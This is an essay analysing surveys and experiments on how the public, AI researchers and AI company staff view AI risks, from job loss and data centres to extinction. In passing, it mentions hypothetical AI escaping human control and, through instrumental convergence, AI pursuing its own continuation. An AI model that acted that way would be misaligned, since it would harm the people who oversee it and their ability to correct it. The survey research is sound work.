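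Many Americans, wherever they live, expect AI to reduce job opportunities but are not concerned about losing their own job. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities in general, but only 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect a decrease in jobs (71% and 73%). In Carnegie's survey, half of Californians expected AI to worsen the job market in their part of the state within three years, but only 31% of workers were concerned about being replaced in that time. A group can be more worried than average about jobs in general and less worried about its own, or the reverse.

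Rural workers also use AI less (49%, compared with 64% of all workers in the Economic Innovation Group's survey), which could explain some of their concern about jobs in general. Non-users in the survey were 31 points more likely than users to see a threat, so the difference in use alone would make rural workers about 5 points more likely than workers overall to see one (0.15 × 31), although selection may explain part of the 31-point gap.

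Results from California also suggest that local industries matter more than whether a place is rural. Diffusion.Au found that between 53% and 59% of voters in Los Angeles, the Inland Empire and the Central Valley were concerned that AI would replace low-paid jobs, compared with 52% of adults statewide. Concern was highest in the Inland Empire, where many people work in warehouses and transport. Los Angeles and the Central Valley fell in the same range, though one is a huge city and the other is mostly farmland. In the state's thinly populated north, which is far from the AI companies, Hopeful Regulators were slightly more common than average.

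These surveys are about jobs, and fear of catastrophe could follow a different pattern. City residents would probably report somewhat more fear of extinction because they are more liberal. In YouGov's 2026 figures, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to be concerned about it. If a city had 20 points more liberals and 20 points fewer conservatives than the countryside, this would produce a gap of about 3 points (0.2 × 17). A single national poll is too small to detect a gap of that size. Even with a larger poll that detected it, researchers would have to adjust for politics before drawing any conclusion about place.

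Comparing broad regions of the country is a poor substitute for comparing cities with the countryside. For example, a table that divides Americans into Northeast, Midwest, South and West puts San Francisco in the same group as rural Montana.

### Opposition to data centres

Data centres are the other kind of geographic exposure, and more Americans oppose them than support them. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported it. The *Topline Report* on artificial intelligence (2026) from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found much less opposition in February and March, with 49% opposed and 21% in favour.

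The results differ mainly because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed the data centres, and 30% did. Only 11% of Quinnipiac's respondents took neither side. Among people who took a side, 73% were opposed in Quinnipiac's poll (65/89) and 70% in Annenberg's (49/70). Quinnipiac also asked about an "AI data center", while Annenberg asked about "new data centers" without mentioning AI. People who dislike AI might object more strongly to the first, but the 3-point difference suggests that any such effect was small.

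Californian voters are no keener than other Americans to live near data centres, although their state has more of the AI industry than any other. In a February 2026 poll of 1,000 likely voters in the state, Emerson College Polling found 47% opposed to data centres in or near their communities and 24% in favour, according to Dallas Express.

| Poll (2026) | Oppose | Support | Neither or no opinion | Opposed among those taking a side |
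| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emerson, California, February | 47 | 24 | 29 | 66 |
| Annenberg, February–March | 49 | 21 | 30 | 70 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 65 | 24 | 11 | 73 |
| Annenberg, June–July | 61 | 14 | 25 | 81 |

Opposition then grew quickly. When Annenberg repeated its question in June and July, 61% were opposed and 14% in favour. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Annenberg had interviewed 1,241 people both times, and opposition among them rose by 12.5 points (95% range 9.0 to 16.1), so the increase was not due to a change in who answered the survey. The increase was 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

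### Data centres and worry about AI

The growth in opposition doesn't seem to come from growing pessimism about AI. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Annenberg's results for people who use AI a lot, a little or not at all also suggest that the two attitudes are largely separate. The table gives the June and July figures.

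| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to affect the US negatively | Oppose data centres in their area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Non-users were 25 points more likely than heavy users to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country, but only 4 points more likely to oppose data centres, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidently, people can like using AI and still not want a data centre near their home.

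The reasons people give are mostly practical. Quinnipiac asked opponents about three possible reasons, and 72% said electricity costs were one of theirs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Noise affects only people who live close to the building, while a utility can spread higher electricity costs across all its customers. Someone 20 miles away may therefore have much the same objection as someone next door. Among supporters, 77% gave job creation as a reason and 47% the chance of a tech hub, although data centres and AI firms are often in different places.

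Quinnipiac's list of reasons included none about AI itself, so opponents of data centres who wanted to slow AI development couldn't say so. The figures show that electricity and water matter a great deal to opponents, but they don't show whether fear of AI matters too. Pollsters could find out by adding "I don't want more powerful AI" to the list, or by asking half the sample about a data centre for AI and the other half about one for online shopping.

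It is less clear whether rural residents are more opposed than other people. They were the most concerned group in the survey that Investigate Midwest described, but Quinnipiac and Annenberg do not report rural and urban respondents separately. Quinnipiac breaks down its results by party, sex, education, age and income, and Annenberg by party, age and use of AI.

Party differences should make rural opposition slightly weaker than urban opposition, because rural areas lean Republican. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of Republicans, 69% of Democrats and 53% of independents were opposed. At these rates, opposition would be 58% in a rural area with 60% Republicans, 30% Democrats and 10% independents, and 63% in a city with the Republican and Democratic shares reversed. If a poll found rural and urban residents equally opposed, rural residents would therefore be more opposed than expected from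 their party affiliations.

Even a poll with rural and urban results would reveal little about people who already have a data centre nearby. Quinnipiac and Annenberg asked everyone about new data centres, so most respondents were imagining one. Actual neighbours may have found the building quieter than they feared, or seen their bills go up. They may also have been unusual from the start, because developers have good reason to build where they expect the least resistance. To separate these effects, researchers could interview the same people before and after a data centre opens, along with people in similar places where nobody builds one.

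## Surveys of AI researchers and company staff

AI researchers are closer to the technology than anyone in the polls so far, including data centre neighbours and chatbot users. The crude deficit model and the psychometric paradigm both predict that researchers will worry less than the public. Researchers are indeed more optimistic, and far fewer of them think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. But in 2023, more than a third put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. It is harder to say whether researchers fear catastrophe more or less than the public does, because none of the surveys below has representative samples of both groups answering the same question about extinction.

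Most of these surveys of AI researchers recruit people who have published AI papers, many of whom work in universities and have never helped build a system like ChatGPT. There is much less evidence about staff at the leading AI companies, and it consists mainly of what some of them have chosen to sign or say.

### More optimistic than the public, with similar worries

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people who had written AI papers in June and July 2024 and published the results in March 2026. They emailed 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 replies from 92 countries. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI. The team compared the responses with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics.

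Among the researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. The benefits were at least as great as the risks according to 87% of researchers and 57% of the public. The remaining 4% of researchers and 15% of the public gave neither answer. Excluding them widens the gap, to 9% of researchers (9/96) and 33% of the public (28/85). The surveys took place a year apart and the researcher survey was global, but researchers based in the UK answered much like the rest.

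Much of the gap seems to come from how people see the benefits. Among the public, 36% didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. When choosing possible harms from a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while researchers' was reduced social contact. These are all present-day harms, so we can't infer from them whether the groups agree about extinction risk. The rankings also don't measure how worried each group is, so one could be much more worried than the other.

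O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public into five types by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The table gives the percentage of scientists and of the public in each type.

| View of AI | Scientists | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9 | 21.2 |
| Ambiguous | 28.8 | 45.9 |
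| Positive | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Sceptical | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Indifferent | 0.2 | 3.1 |

Twice as many scientists were ambivalent as positive. UCL's question about the balance of risks and benefits can't measure this ambivalence, because someone who sees large risks and even larger benefits gives the same answer as someone who sees hardly any risk.

In Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of the public with 1,013 AI experts, the experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. Graduates in the national polls showed a similar mix of optimism and support for oversight.

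### How many researchers worry most about catastrophe

The UCL team also asked researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI, and 3,718 did. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, a result that O'Donovan and colleagues present as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

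The 3.4% figure depends heavily on how the team sorted the answers, because four other categories could also include people who fear that advanced AI will escape human control.

| Category | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Sum | 12.0% |

The five categories in the table add up to 12.0%, which is a maximum because one answer could go into as many as three categories. If the five overlapped as much as possible, only 4% of researchers would be in any of them. The real overlap is probably small, judging by another group of categories. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and the UCL team reports that nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of them. With the same degree of overlap, the five categories in the table would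 cover about 11% of answers (12.0 × 25/26.8).

Some of that 11% had no catastrophe in mind. One person in the "advanced AI" category simply found artificial general intelligence (AGI) the most interesting issue. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An answer under "alignment and control" was about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests, which could describe software that a bank uses today. But some people in the "malicious use" category may have been thinking of weapons that could kill millions.

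Karanam, the main coder, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Still, nearly nine in ten researchers named something that fit none of the five categories.

UCL's 3.4% measures salience, not the share of researchers who think a catastrophe could happen. People can worry about a danger without it being their biggest worry. A researcher who thinks AI fraud is certain and extinction 10% likely might well name fraud as the bigger concern. Similarly, most voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction was likely left AI out of their top two issues.

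### Firms, universities and certainty

In the UCL survey, researchers working in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as might be expected if they play down the dangers of what they sell. But Karanam reports that about the same share of researchers in industry and academia named existential risk.

The other differences are modest. Hype was the main worry of 7% of researchers in firms and 4% of those in universities. Environmental damage was the main worry of almost nobody in firms and 2% of university researchers. Jobs were the main worry of 9% in firms and 7% in universities. That gap could easily be chance, because its margin of error is about 2.3 points if a fifth of the answers came from firms.

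Researchers' main worries about AI varied with their expectations at least as much as with their employer. About half (51%) thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment", on the grounds that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. Their published results show that researchers disagree with each other, but don't measure how certain anyone was. If 50 researchers are sure that AI is safe and 50 are sure that it will end in disaster, the group is deeply divided even though nobody in it is uncertain.

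The UCL team could have come closer to testing the certainty trough with its own data. It asked how much each person's job involved AI, but it doesn't report how the 75% who said "mostly" compared with everyone else. The answers it does report are, if anything, evidence against the trough. On whether AI companies should need permission to train their models on people's work, 25% of the British public and 5% of researchers said they didn't know. This evidence is also weak, because people often say "don't know" about things they have never considered. The certainty trough is also mainly a claim about committed users, whom the UCL team did not survey as a group.

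### Asking for a probability

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. All respondents had to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person also got one of three more direct questions about extinction, chosen at random.

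| Outcome | Median answer | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely bad in the long run (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |

A minority of respondents gave very high estimates, which the median does not reflect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 16.2% on the second question.

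In the last row of the table, the median is higher for extinction through loss of control of AI (10%) than for extinction from AI by any route (5%), although the first is one form of the second. Different people answered the two questions, and the difference between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance. Because people tend to choose round numbers, a shift of a few points across the halfway mark is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The 5% is therefore only a rough estimate.

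Researchers in this survey also worried most about misuse and misinformation. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for false information such as deepfakes. The figure was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. For each scenario, including an AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, more than 30% gave one of those answers. The AI Impacts and UCL results are compatible, since most researchers can think that misinformation is the bigger worry and also that there is a 5% chance of something like extinction.

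The probabilities in the AI Impacts survey are better evidence of uncertainty than anything in the UCL results, because they show that individual researchers were unsure. Of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. This fits the prediction that a technology's makers are unsure about it, although AI Impacts did not survey users for comparison.

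### The dispute over probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They think the question treats researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, reveals little about the diversity and uncertainty of their views, and leaves no room for other ways of describing risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

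Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, defends the method in the group's *FAQ*. She agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, and says they vary so much that most individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate. But she points out that the survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing about the future, because deciding whether to regulate a technology or rush it requires a guess about the size of the harms and benefits, even if nobody writes down the odds.

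I think Grace makes the stronger argument about the diversity of views, since answers ranged from near zero to very high and many people saw a real chance of both extremes.

The complaint about other ways of describing risk is stronger. Grace herself says it isn't clear what researchers had in mind, because the questions combine extinction with "disempowerment", and AI researchers often seem more concerned about outcomes other than literal extinction.

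People may also not mean the numbers they give. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk were nearly a million times lower when they were shown the odds of rare events, such as dying from lightning, before answering. Grace replies that a researcher whose real estimate was one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right, but a person can also write 5% to mean little more than "unlikely but possible".

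Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Grace concludes from this that people with a special interest in AI risk aren't driving the result. It could also mean that people write 5% when they have no real view. However, those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, so more thought doesn't seem to lower the estimate.

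The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. AI Impacts gives response rates of 15% for its own survey and 4% for UCL's, while the UCL team puts its rate at 7.6%. The two figures for UCL differ because the teams are counting different things.

| Share of people invited | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started the survey | 7.6% | 15% |
| Reached the end | 5.3% | 14% |
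| Included in the analysis | 4.3% | 15% |

Measured the same way, AI Impacts' response rate was two to three times as high. It paid participants, and its invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. Only 10.3% of its respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them gave high estimates, excluding their answers would leave the median at 5%, because the new median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

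These findings don't show what the other 85% of invited researchers think, and who responds can greatly affect the results. Before a public event at Harvard, attendees answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

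### Whether knowing the arguments makes experts worry

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. One of those ideas is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. The correlation between familiarity with this idea and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

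The experts' jobs made a much larger difference. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
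| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups are very small. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered, and the industry averages are consistent with a group of 14. The differences between academics and industry staff could easily be due to chance.

Most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship, which people join because they already care about the subject and where they would learn its vocabulary. This handful could have produced nearly all of Field's correlation of −0.23. Being a safety researcher has a correlation of about −0.4 with calling the risks overstated. If it also has a correlation of about 0.5 with knowing the term, that alone would produce a correlation of −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2, even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone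 else. The 0.5 is a guess, but a reasonable one, since 70% of the academics had at most heard of the term. Field acknowledges the risk of self-selection and splits the experts by job to reduce it, but the −0.23 was calculated for all of them together.

In a larger sample, Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. But these researchers may have thought more about the risks because they were already worried, much as worried members of the public may read more about AI.

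Field also had the experts read a short passage, either a warning about technology or a neutral news article, and their views barely changed. If some experts were calm only because they had never encountered the arguments, a good summary should have had some effect. But with 87 people spread over four passages, Field could have detected only a large effect.

Even experts who are sceptical about catastrophic AI risks seem to accept that the subject deserves attention. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

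### Expert surveys published in 2026

The UCL and AI Impacts surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, and more recent studies suggest experts have become more alarmed. In 2023, 35% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

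*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. With practical safety measures, only five risks remained above 10%. These figures are not directly comparable to a 5% chance of extinction, because the experts' examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. The five remaining risks included environmental harm and unemployment, so much of the concern is about present-day harms on a large scale.

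*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. The UCL survey found no such divide over existential risk, perhaps because its industry group included firms of every kind. The contrast is worth following up, but 25 interviews are too few to estimate how common either view is.

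Experts also expect faster progress than the public does. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 survey about when AI will reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median member of the public said 2037, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, said 2028. This question measures expectations rather than fear, but someone who thinks powerful AI is far off has less reason to worry about it now.

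### What company staff sign and say

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI will soon become too capable for people to understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

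The letter is good evidence that concern about losing control isn't confined to outsiders or junior staff. It doesn't show how common that concern is, because the signatories chose themselves and staff who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign. If the companies employed 10,000 people who could have signed, 12% did, and if they employed 50,000, 2% did. Either figure would be a minimum for the share who agreed, because some who agreed may not have seen the letter, may have worried about what their employer would think, or may have found it too weak.

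A signature also doesn't show how afraid someone is. The letter gives no probability of catastrophe, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. The signers also made a mild request, for the tools to slow AI down rather than for a slowdown. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Laura Weidinger, another signatory, wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people had better be intentional about how they introduce it. Someone could hold either view without expecting a disaster.

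Some current and former staff have given their own estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

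Averaging these figures would make no sense, because Irving gave no time limit and Williams's estimate applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought such measures were 50% likely and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40%. Journalists also have more reason to report a researcher who says 70% than one who says 1%.

Many of these statements followed researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible. Others then spoke up, including Paul Christiano, who now sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon,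 according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

If Coxon is right, company staff are more worried than they appear from public statements. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and heard things there that no pollster has. But he was worried enough to resign, so he probably spent more time than most talking to colleagues who shared his worry.

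## Experiments: what changes when people use AI or read about its dangers

The surveys of workers couldn't rule out selection, because the workers or their employers decided who used AI. Experiments assign AI use at random. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers, selection alone left 25% of users and 67% of non-users worried. If a coin toss picks the users instead, about half of each group is worried at the start. The groups will also have roughly the same mix of ages, degrees, incomes and unmeasured traits. If a gap appears afterwards that is too large to be chance, using AI caused it.

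However, random assignment does not affect who agrees to take part, and the experiments test only the amount of AI access or AI news that the researchers provide.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,041 British adults of working age to do three office-style tasks with ChatGPT (504 people) or without it (537). Participants fixed a harsh, misspelled email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two texts for and against a universal basic income were, and answered three questions about a difficult passage adapted from a law school admission test. The two groups were similar, with 67% men in one, 68% in the other, and 79% graduates in both. Everyone then answered the same questions about work, AI and government. The median participant took 28 minutes to complete the tasks and questions.

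The table shows the percentage of people who agreed with each statement or, in the last two rows, thought it likely to come true within five years. The ranges are based on the study's standard errors.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8 | 38.6 | −10.2 | −16.3 to −4.1 |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6 | 58.3 | −8.3 | −14.2 to −2.4 |
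| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9 | 56.4 | +7.5 | +1.4 to +13.6 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7 | 70.5 | +8.8 | +3.1 to +14.5 |
| AI, software or a robot will replace me at work | 19.1 | 16.4 | −2.7 | −7.4 to +2.0 |
| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2 | 9.4 | +0.2 | −3.3 to +3.7 |

The first row comes closest to catastrophic risk, although someone who expects mass unemployment could also call AI a threat to humanity. A 10-point fall is large for such a short session, and it is hard to see what would justify it, since tidying up an email doesn't show participants whether future systems will escape human control. Most of those who used ChatGPT rated it useful, so perhaps a good experience made them warmer towards AI in general. They may also have noticed its weaknesses. When asked at the end what mattered most in dealing with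 AI's effects on the labour market, the ChatGPT group wrote slightly more about the technology's limits than the other group did.

The instructions could also explain some of the difference. The researchers told people in the comparison group not to use their ChatGPT accounts. A ban can make a tool seem suspect, and encouragement can make it seem approved. Haslberger and colleagues had tried out a third group that heard nothing about AI, but many of its members used ChatGPT anyway and their answers were worse, so the researchers left that group out of the final study.

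The experiment found no clear change in views about jobs. It could have missed a small one, but a rise of more than about 2 points in the fear of being replaced by a machine is unlikely.

The results differed by education. Among people without a degree, the share who expected to lose their job because they lacked technological skills rose from 6% to 14% after using ChatGPT, while among graduates it fell from 11% to 8%. The study included only about 210 non-graduates and compared many subgroups, so this difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, using AI makes less educated workers more afraid of colleagues who are better at using it, but not more afraid of AI itself.

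Graduates and non-graduates were about equally likely to see a serious threat to humanity, much as in the national polls. In the group without ChatGPT, 48% of graduates and 51% of non-graduates did. Views differed more by occupation, with 43% of professionals and managers in that group seeing a serious threat, compared with 57% of other workers. After the session with ChatGPT, the figures for these two occupational groups were 37% and 41%. The 14-point gap without ChatGPT is too wide to be chance, though its narrowing to 4 points might be. The gap is a correlation, because nobody assigned people to their occupations.

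### More help for others, or just more help?

People who had used ChatGPT also wanted more help from the state. On five-point scales, their support for government-provided training was 0.21 points higher than the other group's, equivalent to one person in five moving up a step. Their support was also 0.14 points higher for guaranteed jobs and 0.13 points higher for a decent standard of living for the unemployed, though both results were borderline. They placed themselves 0.33 points further left on a political scale from 0 to 10. By the time the study appeared in a journal in 2025, Haslberger and colleagues stressed only the increased support for policies such as training, the finding with the strongest evidence.

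Participants' support for protection rose without the fear for their own jobs that the risk-insurance account requires, so Haslberger and colleagues conclude that participants were thinking of other people. That is plausible, but the researchers never asked them whether other people would lose their jobs to AI. The ChatGPT group's written answers don't fit the explanation very well either. They put slightly less emphasis on job losses and the need for intervention than the comparison group's answers did, whereas concern for displaced workers should have led to more.

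The second task suggests another explanation. Both groups read about a universal basic income, but one did so with ChatGPT's help. If ChatGPT assessed the idea more favourably than participants would have on their own, it could have increased their support for social programmes in general. Repeating the experiment with a politically neutral text would test this.

The sample also limits the results. In spring 2023, YouGov asked 34,211 people whether they had a ChatGPT account and recruited the participants from the 16% who did. Few of the participants were experienced, since 30% used ChatGPT weekly and 23% said they never used it. Leaving out the frequent users hardly changed the results. Haslberger and colleagues think that complete newcomers would have reacted more strongly. But people who had avoided ChatGPT may have had reasons, and half an hour of compulsory use might have annoyed them.

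Participants answered immediately after the tasks, so the study can't show whether the change in their views lasted. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a much longer experiment, in which Microsoft and 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave a random half of them Microsoft's Copilot assistant for six months. This design is close to ideal for studying how using AI affects worry about it, but the study used Microsoft's software to record working habits and did not measure beliefs.

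### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

Most people encounter the idea of an AI catastrophe in the news, and some critics think this coverage is harmful. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. If the critics are right, reading about catastrophe should make people less worried about present-day harms.

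Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about catastrophe, one about present-day harms and one about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing quality would not differ between groups.

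The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
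| AI's capability to cause present-day harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present-day harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present-day harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present-day harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Distraction would show up as negative values in the last four rows, and only one is negative. The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, about three would pass an uncorrected test by chance. The −0.42 narrowly fails the corrected test (p = 0.051, where 0.05 is the usual limit), but the sign reversed in the larger third experiment. If the two results are equally precise, they average to a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which could be chance. The results rule out a large distraction effect, though a small one is still possible.

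The rise in the first two rows is easy to overstate. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press statement about the study, describes the headlines as amplifying fears, but Hoes and Gilardi report that more people thought AI capable of causing a catastrophe. A reader can believe that without becoming more afraid.

Even participants who had just read five stories about catastrophe rated present-day harms above catastrophic ones on capability and on likelihood within ten years. But participants rated the two kinds about equally on how significant each outcome would be if it happened. It is strange to rate extinction as no more significant than bias or misinformation. Perhaps people scored both so high that the scale left no room to rate extinction higher, or perhaps they didn't take the catastrophe items literally. Either way, present-day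 harms seem to worry people more because they seem more likely.

The experiments also made it easy to worry about everything, because participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas ministers, editors and funders have to choose between concerns. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

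That version of the claim needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes one form of it, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present-day harms. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk, and more investment would not necessarily make anyone neglect bias or fraud. An experiment with newspaper readers can't test either step, but a study of what regulators worked on before and after the wave of warnings in 2023 might.

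Other experiments suggest that giving people information about AI changes their policy views in some areas but not in others. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults either no forecast or a forecast that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to ScienceBlog, people came to expect automation slightly sooner, but their support for measures such as retraining or a basic income barely changed. By contrast, King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a field experiment on using AI to carry out public policy, in which people revised their views as they learned more. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a video experiment registered in June 2026, lists expectations about jobs and income, redistribution and AI regulation among its main outcomes, but not fear of catastrophe.

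### Which messages people say would move them

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) believe that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand rules that reduce the risk, but they think talking about extinction is a poor way to achieve this. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they looked for a better way by testing 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025.

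Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times. A message scored about zero if respondents chose it as most and least compelling equally often. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, while inequality, mental health and existential risk scored lower, with existential risk last.

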